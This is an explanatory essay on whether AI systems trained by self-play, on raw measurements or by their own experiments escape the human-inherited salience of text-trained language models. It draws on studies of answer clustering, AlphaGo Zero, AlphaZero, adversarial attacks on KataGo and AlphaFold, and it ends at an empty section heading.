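# Whether training on signals other than human text frees AI from human patterns of attention

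## What inherited salience is and why other training signals might escape it

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn mostly from human writing, by predicting the next word. They pick up facts, opinions and habits of reasoning from it, along with a sense of what is worth talking about. Salience is how easily a person or program notices something and treats it as worth attention, which is separate from knowing about it or valuing it. *Inherited salience* is a model's tendency to attend to what is prominent in its human-written training text and to pass over what that text omits.

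If people have ignored a problem, they have written little about it, and a model that learned from their writing may ignore it too. Some AI researchers want systems to learn from other signals, such as the results of the systems' own actions or measurements that nobody has put into words. Whether such systems would notice what people have missed depends on what models inherit from text and how much of that the other kinds of training escape.

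### How next-word training passes on attention

Training begins by cutting text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, the model gives a probability to every possible next token. The training procedure then computes a penalty of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token the human author actually wrote. The penalty is close to zero when *p* is near 1 and grows as *p* falls. The procedure shifts the model's internal numbers slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty, and repeats this over an enormous quantity of text. Researchers call the result a base model.

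The average penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the frequencies in the text. Suppose that a thousand passages open with "The biggest problem in this town is", and that 400 of them go on to traffic, 250 to rents and one to the damp in the primary school. The best possible predictor gives traffic 40 percent and the damp 0.1 percent. Whether the damp is making children ill has no effect on the penalty. A problem that none of the thousand writers mentioned adds nothing to the penalty either, so these passages never push the model towards it. (Other text might. A model can generalize from articles about damp schools elsewhere, which is why inherited salience is a tendency and not a law.)

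Later stages can narrow things further. Developers tune the base model on sample questions and answers, and then often on human evaluators' ratings, which can be as simple as a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Kahn (2026), in *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves*, points out that this process depends on both what people have written down and what they prefer. When the finished model writes, its software commonly drops unlikely continuations. One common setting keeps only the most likely tokens, up to a combined probability of 90 percent, which would almost certainly exclude the damp school.

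Human writing reflects beliefs, values and patterns of attention, and a model can learn any of these without the others. For example, a model might give a sound figure for yearly deaths from snakebite when asked, and agree that a farm worker's death from a bite is as bad as an office worker's death from heart disease. Neither answer shows a problem with its beliefs or values. But when a health minister asks it for ten problems worth funding, it may still leave out snakebite. This failure is harder to catch than a false belief, because the model answers well when users ask about snakebite, and users who don't think to ask can't tell that anything is missing.

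### Evidence that model answers cluster

The best recent evidence concerns something slightly different from inherited salience, namely how tightly models' answers to open questions bunch together, and whether the human ideas outside the bunches are any good. People might be more varied than models simply because they have more bad ideas. Moon, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Good human thinking populates AI's semantic blind spots*, set out to separate these possibilities, using three tasks:

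- College admissions essays from three US institutions, all from 2022 or earlier so that ChatGPT could not have helped.
- The Alternative Uses Task, a standard creativity test in which people list unusual uses for an object, here a brick or a knife.
- A written solution to the troubles of Becky, a student whose friend and roommate steals food from the pizzeria where they both work.

For each task, the team had GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, answer the same prompts, with answers matched in length or number of ideas.

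Their measure, EDGE (Expansion of Divergent Generative Expression), scores how far an answer extends the range of ideas in a pool. Software converts each sentence, or each listed use, into a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings end up close together. Clustering programs then find groups among them. An answer can score high by lying far from any dense group, such as grinding up a brick for dye when most people build with it or use it as a weight. It can also score high by falling between groups, such as playing "extreme Jenga" with bricks. This second component is 1 − *m*, where *m* is the answer's strongest membership in any one group, on a scale from 0 to 1. The team computed both components with three different text-to-number programs, standardized the six results and averaged them.

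To compare people with the model, they drew 120 human and 120 AI answers a thousand times, pooled each draw, and subtracted the mean AI score from the mean human score. To test whether the outlying human ideas were good, they scored each human answer by its distance from the AI answers alone and checked whether greater distance went with better or worse outcomes. The last column below gives the change in an outcome, in standard deviations, for a human answer one standard deviation further from the AI answers.

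| Task | Answers in the comparison | Human minus AI score | Outcomes for human answers further from the AI's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admissions essays | 1,600 human, 1,000 AI | 0.99 | Creativity +0.33; SAT score +0.10; college grades +0.05 |
| Unusual uses | 481 lists from each | 1.30 | Originality +0.03 (human raters), +0.01 (software) |
| Becky's problem | 1,018 from each | 1.14 | Originality +0.20 (human raters), +0.17 (software); quality +0.02 (human raters); effectiveness +0.04 (software) |

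The gaps in the third column are large, around one standardized unit on every task. The associations with outcomes are more modest. Five of the nine are clearly positive, and the other four are too close to zero to tell whether they are positive or negative. So human ideas that the model rarely produces are on average no worse than the ones it does produce, and on some measures they are more original. The finding is smaller than the paper's title might suggest. The essays are also a weak test of whether human variety is partly junk, because the team used only essays by students who had been admitted and enrolled, and admissions officers had already removed many of the bad ones. The brick and pizzeria tasks had no such filter, and their ratings of quality and effectiveness hardly change.

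Comparing a single model with hundreds of people could make the model look narrow by construction, so Moon and colleagues also compared people with many models. They used answers that Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026) had collected for *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, taking one list of ten uses for a brick from each of 66 models from 12 providers and comparing them with 240 people's lists. The gap was 1.51, larger than the 1.23 for GPT-5-mini alone on the brick. Human ideas far from those of the whole pool of models also received higher originality ratings, by 0.17 from human raters and 0.16 from software.

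Some of that larger gap may come from the instructions. The people had to find unusual uses, while the 66 models, according to the prompt that Moon and colleagues reproduce, only had to list as many uses as they could think of, in words or short phrases. (Patel and colleagues describe their version of the task as demanding originality, so the wording may have been fuller.) The models' entries were also shorter, at under two words each compared with nearly four for the people. Length can't be the full explanation, though, since GPT-5-mini's entries were about eleven words each and still clustered. This check covered only uses for a brick, and the results for the essays and Becky's problem come from just the one model.

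Patel and colleagues looked for a trend over time by comparing models from different companies within nine successive periods between March 2023 and July 2026. They used a distance that is 0 when two answers point in the same direction of meaning. The average distance fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40 on the Alternative Uses Task, and from about 0.34 to just above 0.32 on a broader set of 100 real user requests. They had turned off the setting that discards unlikely words, so cautious sampling alone doesn't explain the clustering. Companies that train on one another's outputs could produce the same trend, and the study can't rule this out.

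Text is responsible for this less directly than one might think. A perfect next-word predictor, sampled faithfully, would be exactly as varied as the people who wrote its training text, and would produce rare ideas as often as they did. Something else has to explain why models are *narrower* than people. The tuning that turns a base model into an assistant is usually suspected, and Fortier, Chen and West (2026) tested that suspicion in *Is Convergence Inevitable?* on models whose developers publish the intermediate stages. The answers were already very alike after the first stage of tuning, in which the model only imitates sample answers and receives no reward.

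They then asked base models for metaphors about time. With a bare prompt, a base model from Meta compared time to many different things, including a rubber band and a worm. When the prompt began in the voice of a cheerful assistant, 87 percent of its metaphors compared time to a river. Two other base models called time a thief in 85 and 76 percent of their metaphors. Tuning could strengthen such preferences but did not easily create new ones. A single training example that called time a sandwich had no detectable effect, and it took five to seven copies to establish the metaphor.

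This makes it likely that the clustering is already latent in what models learn from text, and that the assistant role brings it out. But in a preliminary check, Fortier and colleagues found that frequency in the training text alone could not predict which metaphor would dominate, so the simple picture of the town and its traffic is incomplete. The detailed experiments also cover only five metaphor topics and small models.

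A further limit of this research is that Moon and colleagues did not ask any person or model to name a social problem that gets less attention than it warrants. They measured what some people think of and models seldom do, on tasks about bricks, essays and a pizzeria, so every idea in their "blind spots" came from a person in the study. A model with all the variety of its human sources would close the gap they found, but it would need some other source to learn about problems that almost nobody had written about.

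### The argument for learning from experience

The best-known argument for training AI on signals other than human text is a 2025 essay by David Silver and Richard Sutton, two specialists in reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, and the training procedure adjusts it towards those that earn more reward, a number that scores the results. Silver worked on many of the game-playing programs of the AI laboratory DeepMind, including AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Sutton helped found the field of reinforcement learning.

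Silver and Sutton, in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, accept that imitating people has made AI remarkably general, but they object that its reward usually comes from experts who rate an answer before anyone has seen its consequences. They call this human prejudgement. If an expert dislikes an odd sleep schedule proposed by a health assistant, for example, training steers the assistant away from such advice, even if the schedule would have worked. The system can't find a better strategy when its raters fail to appreciate that strategy. The same reasoning extends to attention, although the essay doesn't make that argument, because a rater who has never noticed a problem has little reason to reward an answer for raising it.

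As a remedy, Silver and Sutton propose what they call grounded rewards, which are measured from an action's consequences in the world. The health assistant's reward could combine resting heart rate, hours of sleep and activity levels. A language tutor's could be the pupil's exam results, and a materials-science system's could be the tensile strength of the materials it designs. People can supply grounded rewards too. Someone who eats a cake and says it tasted good is reporting a consequence, whereas an expert who approves of the recipe after reading it is prejudging the result. Silver and Sutton think such signals are plentiful, and their many examples include cost, hunger, profit, likes, pain and energy consumption. They would let users guide which of these a system pursues. Nearly everything on their list is a quantity that people already name and often record.

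The essay imagines an agent trained on human thoughts and expert answers from earlier eras. Trained on those from 5,000 years ago, it might have reasoned about a physical problem in terms of spirits. It might have appealed to God if they came from 1,000 years ago, to Newton's mechanics if from 300 years ago, and to quantum mechanics if from 50 years ago. People got past each stage by forming hypotheses, running experiments and revising their principles. Without that contact with the world, an agent would become "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge", in the essay's words.

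This argument is strong for beliefs, because experiments can expose the false predictions that a false explanation makes. It is weaker for attention, because the agent in the example is already given a physical problem, and only the quality of its answer changes from century to century. An agent with the learning of 1,000 years ago and a good laboratory might well have discovered that its theory of lightning was wrong, but that doesn't show it would have come to regard the deaths of infants in the next village as a problem to investigate.

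Earlier reinforcement learning did well on closed problems, such as board games and simulations, where there is one precisely defined reward. Silver and Sutton also concede that it did not extend to open-ended problems with many, seemingly ill-defined rewards. They expect the next generation to handle these by combining the breadth of language models with rewards from the real world. Social problems are among the more difficult open-ended problems, since people disagree about what would count as solving them, and often about whether there is a problem at all.

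Silver has since built a company, Ineffable Intelligence, around this idea. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six 'cofounders'*, reports that the London firm, incorporated in November 2025, raised $1.1 billion in April 2026, the largest seed investment ever in Europe. A person familiar with Silver's thinking told Kahn that the company aims to create a superintelligence that "self-discovers the foundations of all knowledge".

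Taken literally, "all knowledge" would include how to run an economy or a government as well as how to play Go. In *Ineffable Intelligence*, the firm's investor Sequoia Capital similarly promises a "superlearner" that goes from basic motor skills to intellectual breakthroughs without relying on human data. These are ambitions, stated by people with a financial stake in them. As Kahn notes in explaining the method, the person training a model by reinforcement learning sets the reward. Sutton has meanwhile cofounded Oak Lab to build agents that never stop learning from experience. According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he estimates that language models amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence.

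### Three routes away from text, and what to ask of them

"Experience" covers several things that could affect attention in different ways, and it helps to take them apart.

With *checkable outcomes*, a system earns reward when it passes a test, such as winning a game, producing a proof that a proof checker accepts, or lowering a patient's heart rate. Nobody's opinion of the answer affects the score, so a strange answer that works scores as well as a familiar one, although a person still chose the test.

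*Raw data* means measurements, such as DNA sequences, images or sensor readings, that no person has described in words. A model can learn from raw data much as a language model learns from text, by predicting the parts hidden from it, without any reward. A telescope's photograph of a patch of sky includes the faint objects that astronomers never wrote about along with the famous ones, but it leaves out objects in patches where nobody pointed the telescope.

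*Self-chosen experiments* go furthest, in principle, toward escaping human salience. The system itself decides what to try or measure next, and choosing what to investigate is a large part of attention. But the system needs a rule for preferring one experiment to another, and if that rule comes from its designers, or from a language model's judgments of what is interesting, human salience may return.

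Actual systems often mix these routes with one another and with text. AlphaProof, a mathematics program that Silver and Sutton hold up as an early success, began with about a hundred thousand proofs by human mathematicians before it generated a hundred million more of its own. Labels such as "trained without human data" therefore settle very little, and each system needs examining on three points:

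- What was the training signal, meaning the thing that told the model during training which of its outputs were better?
- What came out that nobody had written down before?
- Who decided what to look for?

Answers to the second question come in two kinds. *Novelty of means* is a new way to reach a goal that someone had already set. The health assistant would show it if it found a sleep schedule that no doctor would have suggested, and its user's heart rate improved. *Novelty of ends* is a new goal, question or standard of success. An example would be the assistant starting to track some part of the user's life that neither the user nor the designers had ever thought of as a matter of health.

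## Go and chess programs that learned from their own games

Board games are the easiest place to test learning without human examples, because the rules determine who wins. DeepMind ran this test in Go, where two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, capture stones by surrounding them, and score the territory they enclose. In March 2016, its program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one. The 37th move of the second game surprised Lee and the commentators, and people still cite it as an idea that only a machine had found. According to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, AlphaGo estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play that move.

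AlphaGo could make such an estimate because it had learned to predict human experts' moves before it improved by playing against itself. Move 37 therefore shows only that a program can start from human games and go beyond them. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind announced in October 2017, is a cleaner test of what a program would notice if it had never seen a human game.

### How the training loop works

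Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe a loop that starts from a neural network with random internal numbers and repeats four steps:

1. The network takes in the current position and recent moves. It outputs *p*, a probability for every possible move, and *v*, a forecast of the result between −1 (a loss for the player about to move) and +1 (a win).
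2. A tree search improves on the network's first impression. It runs 1,600 simulations, each of which follows a path of moves and replies until it reaches a position the network hasn't yet evaluated. At each fork the search takes the move with the highest *Q* + *U*. *Q* is the average forecast for the positions it has reached through that move, and *U* is a bonus that is larger for moves with a high *p* and shrinks as the search tries them more often. The share of simulations that went through each move gives a new set of probabilities, π, which usually favours much stronger moves than *p* does.
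3. The program plays a whole game against itself, choosing each move from π. The rules then give the result, *z*, which is +1 for the winner and −1 for the loser.
4. The training procedure adjusts the network so that *p* moves closer to π and *v* moves closer to *z*. If the adjusted network wins more than 55 percent of 400 trial games against the best one so far, it takes over the job of generating games.

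The adjustment in the last step lowers a single number, the loss:

*l* = (*z* − *v*)² − Σ π log *p* + *c*‖θ‖²

The first term penalizes wrong forecasts. If the network rated a position at +0.2 and the player went on to lose, the term is (−1 − 0.2)², or 1.44. The middle term, which adds up π log *p* over all possible moves, penalizes the network for giving a low probability to moves that the search favoured. The last term multiplies ‖θ‖², the sum of the squares of all the network's internal numbers (θ), by a small constant *c* (0.0001). This discourages large values, which helps stop the network from memorizing particular games.

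The middle term closely resembles the −log *p* penalty used to train language models, but its target is the result of the program's own search instead of the next word a person wrote.

This gives the program a way to correct its attention. The probabilities *p* work much like salience, since they determine which moves the search looks at first. Suppose the network gives a good move a probability of only 1 percent. If the few simulations that try it reach promising positions, *Q* rises, more simulations follow, and the move might end up with 60 percent of them. The update then raises *p*, so the search looks at the move sooner next time. The designers also mixed random noise into *p* at the start of each search, so that the program might try any legal move, including those it had learned to ignore. All this depends on a complete list of options. The rules of Go provide one, consisting of the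 361 points on the board and the choice to pass.

AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself over three days, then won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days on 29 million games against itself, beat AlphaGo Master 89 to 11. Master used the same learning algorithm but had started from human games. It also used some hand-designed inputs, so the score doesn't isolate the effect of the human data.

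Silver and colleagues made a better-controlled comparison by training a network of the same design as AlphaGo Zero's only to predict expert moves. It predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero's network did, but the self-taught player overtook it in playing strength within 24 hours of training.

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) extended the method to chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. Its program, AlphaZero, uses nearly the same loop, but it scores a draw as 0, skips the trial games in step 4 and always generates new games with the latest network. In chess it played 44 million training games in nine hours, using 5,000 specialized chips to generate them. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, a champion chess program with hand-written rules for judging positions, AlphaZero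 won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none.

In *AlphaGo Zero*, a post announcing the Go program, Silver and Hassabis (2017) described a long-standing ambition of achieving such performance "with no human input". The technical papers are more exact about what people did supply. People gave the programs the rules, including the legal moves and the scoring, and matched the networks to the grid of the board. In Go, they also used the fact that a position keeps its meaning when the board is rotated. Most importantly for attention, people made winning the goal, so whatever these programs discovered was a new way to reach a goal that people already had.

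### What came back without human games

Much of what the programs learned was already known to human players. AlphaZero found the twelve most popular human chess openings. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered several *joseki*, the standard sequences of moves that professionals play in the corners of the board, and later preferred variations that nobody had known. Human beginners soon learn about ladders, which are chases that can run across the whole board, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only late in training.

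McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, looked for human ideas inside the chess network. They labelled positions from 100,000 recorded human games with concepts such as whether a player could capture the enemy queen or was threatening checkmate. They trained *probes*, simple formulas for predicting a label from a small selection of the network's internal numbers. If a probe succeeds on new positions, the network has computed something closely related to the concept. The team repeated this at different layers of the network and stages of training, and compared the results with those of probes given only the raw board.

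Many concepts became readable during training. By step 64,000 of a million, a probe could account for more than three quarters of the variation in Stockfish's overall score for a position. The piece values that best explained AlphaZero's forecasts also settled close to those in beginners' books, where a queen is worth far more than a knight. Piece values emerged before subtler considerations such as king safety.

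A successful probe shows a correlation, and the network might be using some other feature that usually accompanies the concept. But the match with human chess is too broad to be an accident, and AlphaZero can't have learned it from people. Anyone who ignores the queen will lose games. So people find some things salient because they learned to from other people, and some because any good player would discover that they matter. When a language model's attention matches ours, we can't tell from the match alone which explanation applies. A program trained without human examples can help separate the two.

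Human players' first moves in chess grew more varied over time, while AlphaZero's grew less varied during training. McGrath and colleagues measured this variety in bits, where 0 means that everyone plays the same move and 4.32 means that all twenty possible moves are equally common. In the recorded games from before 1800, White nearly always began by advancing the king's pawn two squares, and the variety was 0.33 bits. It rose to 1.87 by the end of the twentieth century as people slowly discovered other good moves. AlphaZero started at 4.32 and narrowed to between 2.76 and 3.02 in three training runs as it discarded bad moves, although deliberate randomness in its training preserved some of the variety.

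People seem to have overlooked some good options, such as the Berlin defence, a reply to the Ruy Lopez opening. Players long thought it slightly worse for Black than the usual reply, until the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, a coauthor of the study, made it fashionable. AlphaZero quickly came to prefer it in two of four training runs, but preferred the usual reply by a similarly large margin in the other two. The two replies are about equally good, so AlphaZero's preference apparently depended on the random numbers at the start of training, which means that a program without human habits can still form arbitrary ones.

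### Looking for ideas that people lacked

McGrath and colleagues' probes could find only concepts that someone had already defined. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to extract ideas that were missing from human chess and teach them to some of the world's best players.

They began with positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one somewhat stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move. These positions were likely to involve something the program had learned late. For each one, the team took the sequence of moves that AlphaZero's search preferred and compared it with weaker sequences that the search had considered. They then looked for a list of numbers, **v**, that solves this problem:

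minimize ‖**v**‖₁ such that **v** · **a**⁺ₜ ≥ **v** · **a**⁻ₜ at every step *t*

Here **a**⁺ₜ holds the network's internal numbers at step *t* of the preferred sequence, and **a**⁻ₜ holds those for a weaker one. The product **v** · **a** measures how strongly a position shows the candidate concept. The condition requires the concept to be at least as present in the preferred sequence as in the weaker one at every step. For plans that work by avoiding something, the inequality is reversed. Minimizing ‖**v**‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of the entries in **v**, leaves most entries at zero and keeps the concept simple.

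Most of the candidates were useless. An earlier preprint, *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), gives details of the two filters that removed them:

- To test whether a concept was teachable, the team trained an early, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated it, and checked whether this student improved on other positions of the same kind. This stage removed 97.6 percent of the candidates.
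- To test whether a concept was new, they tried to rebuild **v** from patterns in the network's responses to 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games, and then from the same number of human positions. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games always gave the better reconstruction. This removed 27.1 percent of the remainder.

The second filter is an indirect test, since it would also pass an idea that strong players understand but rarely get to use. The concepts are also hard to put into words. In one example, most players would capture a pawn with a rook and press their attack on the black king. AlphaZero instead withdraws its queen to the back row and slowly regroups on the other side of the board. This is the only plan that keeps White's advantage.

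The grandmasters Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave each attempted a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The preprint reports percentages and totals without identifying which player earned which score, and the puzzle counts below are calculated from those figures.

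| Grandmaster | Correct before study | Correct after study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

Together, the four grandmasters went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. All four improved, one by only a single puzzle. The new puzzles may have been easier. No comparison group of grandmasters studied unrelated AlphaZero games, so general practice at guessing the program's moves could explain part of the gain. Kramnik had also studied AlphaZero before. The published paper's statement that the results "suggest an improvement" seems about right.

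We can learn more about attention from the grandmasters' comments than from their scores. They called some moves "something new" and one plan "not natural", but the ideas involved were often familiar. In one puzzle AlphaZero uses a bishop to provoke a pawn into advancing, a trick human players know well, but it does so to make a queen sacrifice possible four moves later. Schut and colleagues suspect that AlphaZero and human players differ in which concepts they treat as relevant to a position. People learn rules for the opening, such as moving the king to safety early, and then look for moves that fit them. AlphaZero gives less weight to counting pieces and more to space and activity, and it switches easily between the two sides of the board. This is close to a difference in salience rather than knowledge, because people had the concepts but didn't think of them at the right moment.

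Some human habits that AlphaZero lacks make sense for human players. People get tired, so they simplify a winning position to finish it safely, while AlphaZero's training doesn't reward quick wins. People also complicate drawn positions in the hope that a human opponent will make a mistake.

### How human play changed after AlphaGo

After losing three games to AlphaGo Master in 2017, the world's top-ranked Go player, Ke Jie, said that computers had shown humans to be "completely wrong" about the game, according to *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity*. Programs of the same type soon became free to use. *Computers and chess masters* summarizes research showing that the quality of professional Go players' moves was fairly stable until early 2017, then rose by about two percentage points in under two years. South Korean players doing military service, who had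 no access to the programs, did not improve significantly.

In a 2023 study that the same review describes, Shin and colleagues found that human moves had also become more novel, and that greater novelty was associated with better decisions. *Hybrid social learning* points to a steep rise since 2017 in how often people choose the same move as a program, which suggests that many players were copying moves rather than inventing their own. A copied move can still be new to human play. To the extent that players copy, they have replaced one inherited sense of what matters with another, which also has gaps.

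### The blind spots of self-play

KataGo is a Go program that learns from self-play, much as AlphaZero does, and plays far better than any human. Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a second program, the *adversary*, solely to beat KataGo (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022). The adversary played repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo and could use KataGo's network to predict its replies. It learned only from its own moves in these games, so the training rewarded whatever worked against this one opponent.

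The first adversary won 99.9 percent of its games against KataGo with search turned off. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game when a technicality in the computer scoring rules favoured the adversary. Wang and colleagues blocked this trick and trained a new adversary, which found a weakness in KataGo's play. It leads KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group of stones, then surrounds the group and captures it. KataGo typically predicts a win with more than 99 percent confidence for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before the capture.

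This attack won all 1,048 test games against KataGo playing without search. With 4,096 simulations per move, enough to play much better than the best humans, KataGo still lost 97 percent of the time. Even with ten million simulations per move, which would take more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer, it lost 36 of 50 games. Yet the adversary loses to human amateurs, and training it used about 14 percent as much computing as training KataGo.

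People can also carry out the attack. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, learned it by studying the adversary's games and then won more than 90 percent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online, without computer help. He won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose. Other players have since used ring attacks to beat several other leading Go programs.

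Self-play is a plausible explanation, because it corrects a neglected move only when neglecting it loses a game. The same network plays both sides in training, so poor defense of rings loses games only if the network also attacks rings well. If it never does, *z* contains no information about the problem, and millions more games won't reveal it.

Later attempts to repair KataGo support this view, though they don't prove it. In December 2022 its developer began starting 0.08 percent of its training games from ring positions, and later added others that online players had found. The original adversary soon stopped winning. But after further training, the adversary won 47 percent of its games against a May 2023 version of KataGo, using a slight variation on the attack.

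Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences more thoroughly:

- They attacked KataGo's own repaired networks. Against the version of May 2024, a newly trained adversary won 56 percent of games by building a larger, oblong ring, even though KataGo was using 65,536 simulations per move. Another adversary found an unrelated weakness in a version from December 2023, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones.
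- They ran an arms race of nine rounds, in which KataGo learned to beat the latest adversary and the adversary then learned to beat the new KataGo. The final KataGo nearly always beat the adversaries it had trained against. A new one, whose training took less than 5 percent as much computing, won 81 percent of games when KataGo used 512 simulations per move, although it did worse when KataGo searched more deeply.
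- They replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, a design from image recognition that processes the board differently. Ring attacks beat this program too.

The last result makes it unlikely that the original network design caused the weakness, and Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely remaining cause. None of their defences added ordinary human games to the training, so it is unknown from this work whether such games would have fixed it. Training KataGo on examples of the weakness helped against those examples but did little against new variations. Human players find the variations much alike and easy to handle.

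These programs escaped some human habits by learning without human games. AlphaZero's slow regrouping and AlphaGo Zero's new corner sequences are good evidence. But KataGo failed to learn something that amateurs pick up easily, and people who had used it since 2019 apparently hadn't noticed until an opponent with a different training history exposed the gap.

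## AlphaFold and the proteins biologists had left unstudied

KataGo missed something because its own games never contained it. A program that learns about nature can't generate its own examples as freely, so it needs measurements, and people decide which ones to make. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, is a good test of how much those decisions matter because biologists kept detailed records of which proteins they had measured. Several teams have also studied where research went after the program's release.

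### The problem and the contest

Proteins carry out most of the functions of living cells. Each is a chain of small molecules called amino acids, which come in 20 standard kinds. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape that largely determines what the protein does, and many drugs work by fitting into part of that shape. Biologists can read the order of the amino acids cheaply from DNA, but finding the shape takes an experiment that can last years and cost $100,000 or more. According to *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026), fewer than 0.1 percent of known proteins have a structure determined by experiment.

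For more than 50 years, biologists have asked whether they could predict a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence alone. In 1994 computational biologists started a contest, CASP (Critical Assessment of protein Structure Prediction), to measure progress. Every two years, entrants receive the sequences of proteins whose shapes experimenters have worked out but not yet released. The main score is roughly the percentage of amino acids predicted close to their measured positions, and the assessors treated 90 as equivalent to an experiment. Winners rarely averaged more than 40 before 2018, when the first AlphaFold reached nearly 60. AlphaFold 2 averaged nearly 90 in 2020. Its typical error along the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, while the next best entry's was 2.8.

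People had set the question, the scoring and the pass mark long before DeepMind entered. AlphaFold 2 is a striking example of a new way to reach an existing goal.

### How AlphaFold 2 learned to predict shapes

Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, describe three sources of data:

- **Experimental structures.** These came from the Protein Data Bank, the public archive where laboratories deposit the shapes they have solved. The team used structures released up to April 2018.
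- **Related sequences.** One of the databases covers 2.2 billion protein sequences, some from DNA collected in soil and the sea.
- **The program's own predictions.** An early version predicted shapes for 355,993 sequences. The team kept the confident predictions and trained a new network from scratch, drawing 75 percent of its examples from them and 25 percent from the archive.

To predict a new protein's shape, the program works in four steps:

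1. It searches the databases for related sequences, mostly from other species, and lines them up. Suppose that whenever the 20th amino acid differs between species, the 85th tends to differ too. The two probably touch in the folded protein, so that a change in one requires a matching change in the other. The program can also look up similar known structures, but it does nearly as well without them.
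2. A neural network maintains two tables, one for the aligned sequences and one for every pair of amino acids in the protein, and uses each to update the other. The pairs have to describe a possible object. If A is close to B and B is close to C, then A can't be far from C, so the network updates the pairs in triangles.
3. A second network treats each amino acid as a loose piece with a position and an orientation. All the pieces start at the same point, and the network moves and turns them into place.
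4. The program feeds the result back through both networks several times to refine it.

The main training penalty is proportional to

Σₖ Σᵢ min(*d*ₖᵢ, *d*ₘₐₓ)

Here *d*ₖᵢ is the distance between the predicted and measured positions of atom *i* after the two structures are aligned on amino acid *k*. The cap, *d*ₘₐₓ, stops a few badly misplaced atoms from dominating the total. As in next-word prediction, the penalty measures a mismatch with a recorded answer, but here the answer is a measurement rather than a word someone chose.

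The program also gives each amino acid a confidence score from 0 to 100, called pLDDT, which predicts how well the distances to its neighbours will match an experiment. Jumper and colleagues checked this on 10,795 structures newer than the training data. Average accuracy rose almost one for one with the score, with a correlation of 0.76. But Hill and Stein cite a comparison by Terwilliger and colleagues in which about 10 percent of the "very confidently" placed amino acids were meaningfully out of place.

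### The archive as a record of human attention

The Protein Data Bank held seven structures in 1971, according to *Analysis of crystallization data in the Protein Data Bank* (Kirkwood, Hargreaves and colleagues, 2015). By mid-2022 it held nearly 200,000. More than 105,000 came from eukaryotes, the branch of life that includes animals, plants and fungi, and *RCSB Protein Data Bank (RCSB.org)* reports that more than half of those were human. About 8,000 came from mice, one of the most studied animals in biology.

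*How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge* (Mohnen and Gans, 2026) identifies three forces behind this selection. The main one is demand, since laboratories usually solve a protein's structure because it bears on a disease, a drug or a question about the cell. The second is practicality. The most common method, X-ray crystallography, needs a crystal of the protein, and Kirkwood and colleagues report that only about 18 percent of purified proteins form good enough crystals. *Ten rules for a structural bioinformatic analysis* notes that 20 to 30 percent of genes encode proteins that sit in cell membranes or have no rigid shape, yet these proteins make up less than 2 percent of the archive. Third, early choices influenced later ones, because experimenters can use a solved structure as a starting model, which makes related proteins easier to solve.

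From 2000 to 2017, the US Protein Structure Initiative chose targets from large protein families in which nobody had solved a structure. Fewer than 3 percent of its targets led to a structure in the Protein Data Bank. Choosing neglected proteins was evidently not enough to get their structures solved when the available methods suited other proteins better.

### Where the predictions are weaker

AlphaFold mostly works even where the archive has little data. Jumper and colleagues found that it was also accurate on kinds of fold that were new to the archive, and Hill and Stein found that its average confidence was nearly identical for proteins with and without an earlier experimental structure. This is probably because the same chemistry folds famous and obscure proteins, so what a network learns from one applies to the other. The result gives some support to the idea that raw data can free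 a model from human attention, since a model can learn a general rule from a biased sample if the rule also holds outside it.

AlphaFold's accuracy falls substantially when it can find fewer than about 30 related sequences, and improves little beyond about 100. Accuracy is also much lower for proteins that get their shape mainly from contact with other proteins.

AlphaFold also has difficulty with proteins that take several shapes, and this is a direct effect of the archive it learned from. Jumper and colleagues explain that training leads AlphaFold to produce the structure most likely to appear in the Protein Data Bank. If a protein changes shape when it binds to a drug or a partner molecule, the program will typically give one default shape, although a biologist may need the other. *AlphaFold two years on* (2024) lists predicting all of a protein's working shapes among the tasks that remained.

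### Why biologists study so few genes

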